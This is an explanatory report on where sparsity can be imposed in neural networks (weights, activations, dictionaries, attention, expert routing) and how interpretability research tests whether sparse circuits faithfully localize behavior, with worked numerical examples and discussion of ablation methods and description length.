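# Where sparsity is imposed in neural networks, and what each choice buys for understanding them

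## What does it mean for a network to be sparse, and where can sparsity be put?

A neural network is sparse when most of the numbers in some part of it are zero. Those numbers can be weights or activations. The network learns its weights during training, and they then stay the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate results that the network computes from its weights and a particular input, so they change with the input. In an ordinary, or dense, model, almost all of the weights are nonzero.

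Engineers like sparsity because hardware can skip multiplications by zero. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025) surveys the subject with that use in mind. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs, like sparsity because a computation with few nonzero parts leaves less to inspect. Whether inspecting those parts explains anything depends largely on where the zeros are.

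### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from language models, and nearly all of these are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it.

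Two kinds of layer alternate. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one token position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector h by a weight matrix, puts each resulting number through a nonlinear function σ, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the width of the stream:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here b₁ and b₂ are biases, constant offsets that are also learned in training. The outputs of σ are the activations of the layer's neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, then, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and everything they compute has to pass through the stream to reach later layers.

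The other kind of layer, attention, moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. To update a position, the head takes the dot product (the sum of the entry-by-entry products) of that position's query with the key at the same position and at each earlier one. The softmax function turns these scores into positive proportions that sum to one. The head then mixes the values, which carry the information being moved, in those proportions and adds the result to the stream. The queries and keys therefore determine how much information comes from each position. Softmax uses exponentials, which are never exactly zero, so an unmodified head takes at least a little from every position it can read.

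### Three features in two dimensions

Many neurons in a language model's MLPs respond to several concepts with no evident connection. These neurons are called polysemantic, and neurons that respond to a single concept are called monosemantic. Because so many neurons are polysemantic, the obvious way to study an MLP, which is to find out what activates each neuron, mostly works poorly in language models.

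The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in German", and researchers usually assume that the network represents it as a direction in the space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. Its model compresses a list of features x into a smaller number of dimensions, h = Wx, then reconstructs the list as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

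Take three equally important features, A, B and C, and only two dimensions. The best way to overlap them is an equilateral triangle, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. With the bias at zero, storing and recovering the features goes like this:

| Features present | Stored vector h | Recovered A, B, C before ReLU | After ReLU |
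|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The two values of −0.5 in the top row are interference from A, whose direction contributes to the readings for B and C even though both are absent. Here, ReLU removes the interference because it is negative. When A and B occur together, each is read at half strength. When all three occur, they cancel, and all three readings are zero.

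So the arrangement helps only if the features rarely coincide. Suppose each is either 0 or 1 and is present 5% of the time, independently of the others. Two or more then coincide on about 0.7% of inputs, and the average squared error, summed over the three features, is roughly 0.004. If we instead give A and B a dimension each, drop C, and always guess C's average, the error is about 0.05, roughly twelve times that of superposition. But if each feature is present half the time, superposition's error is 0.56 and the error from dropping C is 0.25, so dropping C is better.

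The trained toy models fit the same pattern. Given five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, they kept only the top two features when the features were always active. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent 80% of the time) they kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% they kept all five, as a pentagon. Unlike in the triangle, neighboring directions in the pentagon have a positive dot product, about 0.31. ReLU lets positive leaks through, so the model has to learn a negative bias to suppress them. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) attributes the harm to positive overlap, because a more positive dot product makes a spurious activation more likely to corrupt the recovered feature. In larger toy models, the leaks appear as off-diagonal entries in WᵀW, the table of all pairwise dot products. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports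 that these entries are minimal at low compression and substantial once many features share the space.

If the two dimensions of the triangle are two neurons, the first takes the value 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C, so it responds to all three features and doesn't represent any one of them. The three directions are meaningful, but neither neuron lies along B or C. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with ten features, five neurons and a ReLU on the hidden layer. When features were present at least half the time, every neuron was monosemantic. When they were present 5 to 8% of the time, the model represented eight features with the five neurons, and all five became polysemantic.

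It is uncertain how far these toy results carry over to large models. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they point out that neurons can be polysemantic without it. Rotating the features away from the neuron axes is enough to cause this. For example, two features along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) do not interfere, yet each of the two neurons responds to both. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) also distinguish polysemanticity from superposition in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*. A method that removes superposition therefore does not necessarily produce readable neurons.

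### From sparse features to sparse networks

This report has so far used "sparse" in two senses. Feature sparsity is a property of the data. Most features are absent from most inputs, which makes superposition worthwhile. The remedies researchers propose for superposition put sparsity into the network or into a description of it.

Elhage and colleagues discussed several ways to deal with superposition. One is to penalize activations during training until features stop overlapping. This worked in the toy models but raised the loss, and they expected the increase to be large in real models, since superposition in effect makes a network bigger than it is. Another is to leave the trained model alone and fit more directions to its activations than they have dimensions. A result from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, gives some hope for this approach. A long vector squeezed into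 fewer dimensions generally can't be recovered, but it often can if most of its entries were zero. A third proposal was to change how much computation a neuron takes. In a dense model, an idle neuron takes as much computation as an active one, which favors sharing neurons between features. If a model could skip idle neurons, giving each feature its own neuron would take less computation.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give a separate argument for sparse weights in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They reason that a neuron with only a few connections to the residual stream cannot easily spread a concept over many dimensions. Having few connections should also make it easier to follow a circuit, a set of units and connections said to carry out a behavior. Whether the circuit does carry out that behavior must be tested separately.

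Three tools recur in all of this work, whatever it is that researchers want to make sparse:

- **L0** is the number of nonzero entries. For the vector (3, 0, −0.5, 0) it is 2.
- **The L1 penalty** adds the sum of absolute values, here 3.5, times a chosen constant, to the loss that training minimizes.
- **Top-k selection** keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1 the vector becomes (3, 0, 0, 0).

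People usually care about L0, the number of nonzero entries, but a small change to a nonzero entry doesn't change that number, so L0 gives gradient descent no training signal. L1 does give a signal, but it also shrinks the large entries that should be kept. Top-k avoids this shrinkage but requires choosing k.

### Where the zeros go

One place to put sparsity is in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a wide learned dictionary that rebuilds an activation vector from a few active entries, called latents. Another is in a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces MLP layers with several parallel sublayers, called experts. A small network called the router selects a few experts to process each token.

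| Place | What is zero | Do the zeros change with the input? | Where the sparsity comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Most entries of the weight matrices, so most connections | No | Built in during training, or added by removing weights from a trained model |
| Neuron activations | The outputs of most neurons on a given token | Yes | Built in through the activation function, a penalty or top-k; further training can add it |
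| Learned dictionary | Most latents, for a given activation vector | Yes | A second model fitted to the first, which stays dense |
| Attention patterns | The proportions a head draws from most other positions | Yes, if learned; no, if designers fix the allowed positions in advance | Built in, or added by further training |
| Expert routing | The contributions of most experts to a given token | Yes | Normally built in |

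The third column matches the distinction that *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of methods for making networks smaller and faster, draws between sparsity of the model itself and "ephemeral" sparsity, which depends on the example. This distinction affects what one can conclude from a zero. A zero weight removes a direct connection for every input, although an indirect route through other units may remain. One can conclude much less from a neuron that is inactive on one token, because its weights are still in place and it may affect the output on the next.

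When a dictionary is trained on a network's activations, the sparsity is in the dictionary's latents rather than in the network itself. The latents describe the network only to the extent that the reconstructed vector matches the original, and no latent represents the reconstruction error. Sparse attention and routing show what was chosen but not why. A sparse attention pattern shows which positions a head drew from, but the reason lies in the queries and keys. Similarly, knowing that a token went to expert 7 doesn't explain the rule the router used to send it there.

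The table omits one variant, in which some researchers split a dense weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces and look for a split where only a few pieces matter on any one input. The weights stay dense, and the sparsity is in which pieces the computation uses.

Whether a neuron's activation can be exactly zero depends on the activation function. ReLU outputs zero for any negative input. Modern language models mostly use smoother functions such as GELU and Swish, which, as Tasou and colleagues explain, shrink small inputs without setting them to zero. The L0 of the activations in such a model is therefore close to the total number of neurons, even if many activations are tiny. Getting exact zeros requires changing the function or applying top-k.

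A network that is sparse in one of these places need not be sparse in the others. A neuron with only four nonzero input weights out of a thousand will still fire on every token if those four inputs are always strongly positive. Sparse firing doesn't require sparse weights either, since a neuron with a thousand nonzero weights will hardly ever fire if its bias is negative enough. The difference is easiest to miss in mixture-of-experts models. With 64 experts and two active per token, each token passes through about 3% of the expert weights, but hardly any of the model's weights are zero, and each selected expert is a dense network. Gao and colleagues therefore call these models weight-dense.

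Their own transformers are close to the reverse. In the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, but up to one activation in four can be nonzero. At the stream width of 2,048 used in most of their experiments, each layer still reads up to 512 nonzero values per token. They found that adding some activation sparsity to sparse weights helped, but too much hurt. They also suggest adding experts, reasoning that a model that uses only part of its weights on each token might be able to have more nonzero weights in total before its computations start to overlap.

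## How can one tell whether a behavior has been localized or the complexity has moved?

A behavior is localizable if a small, identifiable set of parts carries it out in the unaltered model. Most measures in this literature test only part of that definition. A good search can usually find a few parts that do a task on their own, but it is harder to show that the full model relies on them and that the description has not grown longer elsewhere.

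### Circuit size at a fixed loss

Gao and colleagues count the parts of a model that a task needs. They wrote 20 small Python tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the correct token's probability, so 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 0.86. They kept the loss fixed because a circuit could otherwise shrink by performing worse.

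Their search puts a switch on every node. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a single read from or write to the residual stream. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation. Like L0, an on-off switch provides no useful gradient, so the researchers train a continuous parameter behind each switch and use the slope of a smooth curve in place of the switch's own. The search minimizes the task loss plus a constant times the number of nodes left on. They then count the edges, the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

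A size found this way is an upper bound, since a better search might find a smaller circuit. When Gao and colleagues instead chose nodes by gradient attribution, which estimates each node's effect from the slope of the loss, they got much larger circuits at every target loss. A difference in circuit size between two models can therefore come partly from the search. Circuit size also depends on the stopping rule. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses a method that removes an edge whenever this changes the output by less than a threshold, and raising the threshold gives smaller circuits that deviate further from the full model. Task loss also has a limitation. It compares the circuit with the correct answer, so a circuit scores well for answering correctly even where the full model does not.

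### Faithfulness and completeness

Two normalized scores compare the circuit with the model itself. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, apply them to subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Their metric m is the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs, averaged over many sentences. Write m(M) for the full model, m(C) for the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, m(M∖C) for the model with only the circuit ablated, and m(∅) for the model with every node ablated. Then:

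faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the full model scores 4 and the fully ablated one scores 1. If the circuit alone scores 3.7, its faithfulness is 2.7/3, or 0.9. If the model without the circuit scores 1.3, the circuit's completeness is 0.3/3, or 0.1. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and, despite the name, completeness 0, because removing it lowers the model's score to that of the fully ablated one.

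Both scores use averages, which can hide errors. If the full model scores 4 on every sentence, a circuit that scores 7 on half of them and 1 on the rest still has a faithfulness of 1.

The scores can also miss a backup part. Suppose parts A and B do the same work, either is enough, and both act through a later part R. The circuit {A, R} has faithfulness 1. Removing it disables the model, since nothing works without R, so completeness is 0. Both scores are perfect, even though the circuit omits B. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a stricter version of completeness, which requires that removing any subset of the circuit's parts have about the same effect on the circuit as on the full model. {A, R} fails this test because removing A breaks the circuit but not the model, which still has B. However, a circuit of 20 parts has over a million subsets to test.

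*Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models further to concentrate a behavior in fewer edges, ran such exhaustive checks on small circuits. A median of 15% of a circuit's edges mattered individually. In five of the seven cases small enough to test every subset, a smaller part of the circuit was also faithful. Cutting the whole circuit lowered median accuracy to 0.52, while cutting the same number of random edges left it at 0.98. So the edges mattered as a group, but the circuits were often not minimal.

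### Whether the units are readable

A small circuit doesn't help much if nobody can tell what its units represent. One test is k-sparse probing, which *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) applied to over 100 features in seven language models. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations, and a k-sparse probe may use at most k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 does well, one neuron carries much of the information about that property. Choosing the neurons is hard because a layer with 4,096 neurons has almost ten quadrillion sets of five. The researchers therefore first keep the neurons whose average activation differs most between text with the property and text without it. They then repeatedly retrain the probe with fewer neurons or, for small k, use an exact method.

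The result of a probe depends heavily on the negative examples. Suppose we want to find a neuron that responds to politicians. If all the negative examples are random words, a neuron that responds to any person will score just as well. If they are all names of other people, a neuron that responds to political content in general will also score well. A probe also shows only correlation, because a neuron can contain information that the model doesn't use. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) ran single-latent probes on a learned dictionary and found that some of the best-scoring latents seemed unrelated to the meaning of the task.

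Automated explanation scores start from the unit instead. A language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a short explanation, which a second model uses to predict the latent's activity. In simulation scoring, the second model predicts the activation strength at each token. In detection, it predicts only whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage, and in fuzzing, whether the latent is active on a highlighted token. A low score can mean that the latent is incoherent or that the explanation was bad. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also found that some automated labels were wrong.

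Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, test whether a latent is interpretable without writing an explanation of it. In their version of intruder detection, a judge sees five short passages, four that activate the latent and one that doesn't, and picks the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 56 latents from a small language model, the two researchers averaged 65% accuracy, and 78% on the strongest activations. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the judge, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs.

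They also ran a variant in which all five passages activated the latent, but one at a different strength. If latents only marked a concept as present or absent, judges should do no better than chance, or 20%. With four strong examples and one weak one, a language model found the intruder 51% of the time, so weak activations often occur in noticeably different text. The ordinary test can be too easy because the intruder usually comes from unrelated text. A judge can find it by recognizing that a latent is about law, without knowing which legal idea it tracks. Like the explanation scores above, the test also doesn't measure the latent's effect on the output. A more demanding test would run the model on predicted activations in place of the real ones. Paulo and Belrose report that their earlier attempt at this had mostly negative results.

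### What to put in place of an ablated part

Faithfulness, completeness and circuit size all depend on ablation, and a researcher who ablates a part has to replace its activation with something.

| Ablation | What replaces the part's contribution | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Zero may be a value the network never encounters there |
| Mean | The part's average over a dataset | Keeps any constant contribution; the averages may never occur together |
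| Resample | The part's value on another input | Misses whatever the two inputs have in common |
| Random partial | The contribution times a random factor | Rarely tries the worst combination |
| Adversarial | The contribution times a factor chosen to change the output most | Can exploit noise that never matters in practice |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that we have no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on half the inputs and 6 on the rest, and later layers have adapted to something near 5. Mean ablation sets the activation to 5, a change of 1, while zero ablation changes it by 4 or 6. Zero ablation would make the neuron look much more important for telling the inputs apart than it is.

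Resampling has the opposite problem if the two inputs are too similar. One of Gao and colleagues' tasks uses pairs of programs that differ in a variable's type but share its name. Swapping activations within a pair leaves the name intact, so the test doesn't check the part of the circuit that copies the name. This is one reason they chose mean ablation. They acknowledge that mean ablation is weaker than causal scrubbing, which replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from any other input and also swaps values that supposedly mean the same thing. In their early results, the first part of causal scrubbing alone was much harder to pass than mean ablation.

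The choice of replacement value seems to matter more when more of the model is ablated. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, the model sees sums whose answers are all one too high and learns to continue the pattern. Ablating the attention heads responsible made it go back to ordinary addition every time, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value from a matched input. But those experiments removed only a few heads, while testing whether a circuit is sufficient means ablating nearly everything outside it. *Circuit Condensation* found circuits using resampling and then tested them with mean ablation. On a task about completing code documentation, the circuits in two models scored 0.00 under mean ablation, while one in a third model still scored 0.92. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) explains that such tests are unreliable because keeping only a subset of the model pushes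 its activations far from their usual values, by an amount unrelated to whether the subset is the real circuit.

Removing a single part can mislead too, because later parts respond to the change. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of the right answer and a later head normally subtracts 1 from whichever answer is leading. Without the first head, the second may stop subtracting, so the score drops by 2 instead of 3. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes several known cases of such compensation, including a head in the language model GPT-2 Small that suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting.

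### Large terms that cancel

A more serious problem arises when two large contributions cancel. Take a model whose output is the sum of three parts, 1 + 5 − 5:

| Parts removed | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Both 5 and −5 | 1 |
| Only 5 | −4 |
| Only −5 | 6 |

Removing both large terms leaves the output unchanged, so joint ablation makes them look unused, even though removing either one alone would change the output a lot.

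A pruning search will find pairs of units that cancel, because dropping both makes the circuit smaller without raising the loss. It can also create a behavior the full model lacks by removing only one unit of a pair. Suppose one unit computes the right answer x, which is equally often 1 and −1, and another computes −x. The full model's output is their sum, which is always 0, so it favors neither answer. A search that rewards right answers keeps the first unit and ablates the second, leaving a one-unit circuit that is always right. The circuit also passes the usual test of necessity, because removing the first unit from the full model leaves −x, which is always wrong. Only a comparison with the full model's output reveals the mistake.

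Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation by arguing that pushing a model into unusual states should hurt performance much more often than it helps. That is plausible for an arbitrary set of ablations, but a search tries many sets and keeps the ones that help, so its results can include rare exceptions.

The remedy is a stricter definition of "unused". *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines parts as inactive on an input only if removing them fully or partly, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged. There are too many combinations to check, so Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey sample them in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). They give each part an importance g between 0 and 1 and multiply its contribution by a random number between g and 1. A part with g = 1 therefore stays intact, while a part with g = 0 can be scaled by anything from 0 to 1. If both large terms in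 the example had g = 0, the average squared error would be about 4.2, so the pair would no longer look unused.

Random sampling can still miss cancellations spread over many parts. Suppose 50 supposedly unused parts each contribute 0.1 and another 50 each contribute −0.1. Scaling each part by a random factor between 0 and 1 typically changes the output by only about 0.3, because the errors mostly cancel. An adversary that keeps all the positive parts and removes all the negative ones changes it by 5. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues train against such an adversary in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), but they caution that demanding complete robustness could rule out good explanations because of combinations that almost never arise.

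### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A circuit that is faithful on the inputs used to test it may not be faithful on others. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small two-layer transformers to predict the closing brackets in sequences of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. The researchers then simplified the second attention layer by keeping only the few directions along which its queries and keys varied most.

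Four dimensions were enough for the simplified model to nearly match the original's predictions on bracket patterns seen in training. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's. Anyone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

Another simplification made attention completely sparse by putting all the weight on the highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so researchers relying on it would have overestimated how well the original handles such nesting.

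The gap also appeared in larger models that predicted the next character of Java code. Simplified heads matched the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The worst case was simplifying a head that seems to help copy names from earlier in the text, where agreement with the original on repeated words fell to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. The researchers suggest that a feature can account for little of the variation in familiar data and still be essential on new data. These were small models with one component simplified at a time, and most of the simplifications were not sparse. But a pruning search also fits its circuit to a sample of inputs, so it could fail in the same way.

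### Where the complexity can go

A circuit can pass all these tests and still owe its small size to a complicated part of the system that nobody counted.

| Where complexity can go | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| More units | A dictionary grows from a thousand latents to a million | The total number of units as well as the number active |
| More connections | Simple units each read from hundreds of others | Edges per unit |
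| Magnitudes | A unit's strength encodes how deeply brackets are nested | Whether the behavior survives if units can take only two values |
| The selection mechanism | A router picks the active experts | Whether anyone can state the rule it follows |
| An unexplained remainder | A dictionary's reconstruction error | How much the behavior depends on the error |
| Extra compute | Training and running a sparse model costs more | Cost at equal performance |

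Gao and colleagues replaced each node's activation with a step function that allowed only two values and measured the task loss. At a fixed total number of weights, sparser weights gave smaller circuits but generally made the nodes harder to reduce to two values, though the results were noisy. Part of what the edges had encoded may have moved into the magnitudes of the activations.

In Arora and colleagues' comparison, a circuit built from dictionary latents may also include the dictionary's error term, the part of the activations it fails to reconstruct, as a node if its effect is large enough. Gao and colleagues explain that scattered zeros usually prevent a model from using the fast matrix hardware on an Nvidia H100 chip, which performs about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

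Description length measures several of these quantities in bits. There are C(N, k) ways to choose k active units out of N, so naming the active set takes log₂ C(N, k) bits. That is about 138 bits for 20 units out of 1,000 and about 338 for 20 out of 1,000,000. L0 is 20 in both cases, but the larger dictionary needs about 200 more bits per input. Naming 64 active units out of 1,000 would take about as many bits as naming 20 out of 1,000,000. If each active unit's strength needs 8 bits, 20 units need another 160 bits, which is more than it takes to name them in the smaller dictionary.

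The description must also include the dictionary. If each latent is a vector of 1,000 numbers at 8 bits each, a thousand latents take 8 million bits and a million take 8 billion. Spread over a million inputs, that is 8 bits per input for the small dictionary and 8,000 for the large one. Leaving out these bits can make a useless explanation look ideal. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) imagine giving every training example its own piece of the network, built to produce the right output for that example alone. Only one piece is active at a time, and naming it among a million takes just 20 bits. But the pieces are effectively a lookup table and explain nothing about how the network works.

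Sparse weights have a similar drawback. Gao and colleagues note that the number of bits needed to specify which weights are nonzero grows roughly as the number of nonzero weights times the logarithm of the total. Doubling the size of a very sparse model while keeping a million nonzero weights therefore adds about a million bits to the description of where those weights are.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, build a general theory on this kind of accounting. They divide the description of a model into an explanation and the corrections needed to recover the model's actual behavior, and look for the shortest explanation whose errors stay below a chosen limit. The description of the model's structure also has two parts, the wiring diagram and the components. Splitting a component into simpler ones shortens the description of the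 components but lengthens that of the wiring.

A function that reports whether an odd number of its 16 yes-or-no inputs are "yes" can be built as a single component or as a chain of 15 small gates. The single component is a table with 2¹⁶ = 65,536 one-bit entries and almost no wiring. In the chain, each gate compares two signals, and describing it takes 4 bits for its table and 10 bits to name its two inputs among 31 possible signals. The whole chain therefore takes 210 bits to describe, compared with 65,536 for the single table. Almost no table filled in at random has a shorter description, so building one from two-input gates almost always takes more than 2,000 gates, and nearly all the complexity ends up in the wiring.

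Whether sparse parts make a network simpler therefore depends on which of these two cases its computations resemble. Gauderis and colleagues expect the favorable one. They cite a theorem that any efficiently computable function can be broken into pieces with only a few inputs each, and that the number of pieces grows polynomially with the size of the problem. That can still be far too many pieces for a person to follow. They also grant that a short description can use pieces that people find hard to interpret. Their argument that short descriptions and interpretable pieces usually go together relies on the conjecture that people can understand most of the important behavior of an intelligent system.

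## Does sparse activation make single neurons readable?

A neuron is readable if one description covers everything that makes it fire. Limiting how many neurons fire at once might make more of them readable, because the network can no longer spread each feature over hundreds of neurons. This assumes that features tend to line up with neurons, and the reason to expect that is the MLP's nonlinear function.

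### Why the neuron axes are special

Suppose an MLP had no nonlinear function and only multiplied the stream vector h by W₁ and then by W₂. We could apply any rotation R after W₁ and undo it before W₂ without changing the output: W₂R⁻¹RW₁h = W₂W₁h. The hidden numbers would generally change, but we would have no reason to treat the original ones, rather than the rotated ones, as the layer's real units.

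A function that acts on each number separately removes this freedom. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The result therefore depends on which axes ReLU is applied along. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls axes singled out in this way a privileged basis. A transformer's MLP neurons have one, but its residual stream does not. The paper adds that a privileged basis makes it plausible, but not guaranteed, that features line up with neurons. Training can still favor overlapping features when a network has more features than neurons.

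*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) studies this effect in isolation, using an activation function that acts along directions researchers can choose and rotate freely, instead of along the coordinate axes. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) reports that the networks' representations tended to align with the chosen directions, and that the alignment moved when the directions were rotated.

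Activation functions also differ in how many neurons they let fire. ReLU sets no limit, while top-k sets an exact one. A third approach makes neurons compete without a hard cutoff. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each input by its softmax proportion:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

| Input | ReLU | Top-2 | SoLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, −1) | (4, 1, 4, 0) | (4, 0, 4, 0) | (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, −0.003) |
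| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 2, 2) | two of the four 2s | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

The last two inputs both have length 4. SoLU barely changes the one that lies along a single neuron, but it shrinks the one spread over four neurons to length 1. A vector of length 4 spread evenly over 100 neurons would shrink to length 0.04. Training a network with this function therefore favors giving a feature its own neuron.

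### SoLU and the features it hid

Elhage and colleagues introduced SoLU to make single neurons readable. On its own, it made neurons seem much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by following SoLU with LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. With this step, SoLU models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models within about 5% of their size.

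To measure readability, the researchers examined 60 random neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each, reading about 20 passages where the neuron fired strongly, and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. Sparse activation raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60% in models with 1 to 40 layers. Some of the neurons they found were quite specific, such as three that responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively.

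Two other results weaken the case for SoLU. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the standard model and the SoLU model, so SoLU itself may account for only part of the gain. In the largest model, which had 64 layers, the share of readable neurons was 42% with SoLU and 33% without. With 60 neurons rated per model, that is a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance.

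The LayerNorm step could also restore what SoLU had suppressed. Its output stays the same when every entry is multiplied by the same constant, so (2, 0, 2, 0) and (0.02, 0, 0.02, 0) both become (1, −1, 1, −1). A feature spread thinly over many neurons therefore looks negligible right after SoLU, where the researchers inspected the activations, but returns to full size after LayerNorm. This works best when no neuron in the layer is firing strongly, since a large entry would keep the small ones small. Dividing by the softmax's total changes only the activations that researchers inspect, and has no effect on what these models compute, because LayerNorm cancels it.

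Elhage and colleagues looked for signs of such hidden features in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples by hand and found that weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal, and the person sorting knew which examples were which, but the result fits the theory. They concluded that SoLU had made some features easier to read while probably making others harder to find. They also took the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since the models improved once they could overlap features again.

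In a later note on the paper, the researchers were more pessimistic about their measure. Reading only the examples that activate a neuron most strongly shows whether it has one meaning when it fires strongly. An architecture that favors large activations with one clear meaning can therefore score well while small activations carry the rest of the information.

### Small circuits from ordinary neurons

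Arora and colleagues asked, without changing the model, whether earlier work had dismissed ordinary neurons too soon. Many earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, the vector it adds to the residual stream after multiplying by W₂. That vector has no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues instead used the neuron activations just before W₂.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with about 459,000 MLP neurons, on the subject-verb agreement task described earlier. For each of four sentence types, they scored every unit on 300 sentence pairs that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They kept the highest-scoring units, set the rest to their average values, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP outputs. The difference also appeared in two Gemma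 2 models.

When the researchers scored units with their first method, Integrated Gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE latents. Integrated Gradients moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on one sentence of the pair to its value on the other. It averages the slope of the model's output with respect to that activation across the steps, then multiplies the average by the total change in activation. This estimate can be noisy in deep models, so the researchers switched to RelP, which holds the model's nonlinear parts, such as the attention proportions, fixed at their values for the current input. RelP needs only one slope calculation instead of ten.

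With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap with SAEs closed. The researchers used RelP to choose the neurons, but tested the resulting circuits on the original model. They counted a neuron separately at each token position, so the number of distinct neurons could be below 200. The advantage of activations over outputs also held when the scoring method used only one sentence from each pair, and when zero ablation replaced mean ablation.

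This is good evidence that small circuits don't require learned dictionaries, at least on this narrow task. The sentences in each dataset follow the same template, and mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across them. The 200 neurons therefore explain how the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb, but not everything it does to complete the sentence.

The connections were much less sparse than the neurons. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness, or about 100 edges per neuron. A circuit with few neurons can therefore still have far too many connections to follow in a diagram.

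They also traced how a version of the model trained to follow instructions answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" After excluding 12 neurons that were active on everything, they found 257 with high scores. They hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". To test each group, they multiplied its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state.

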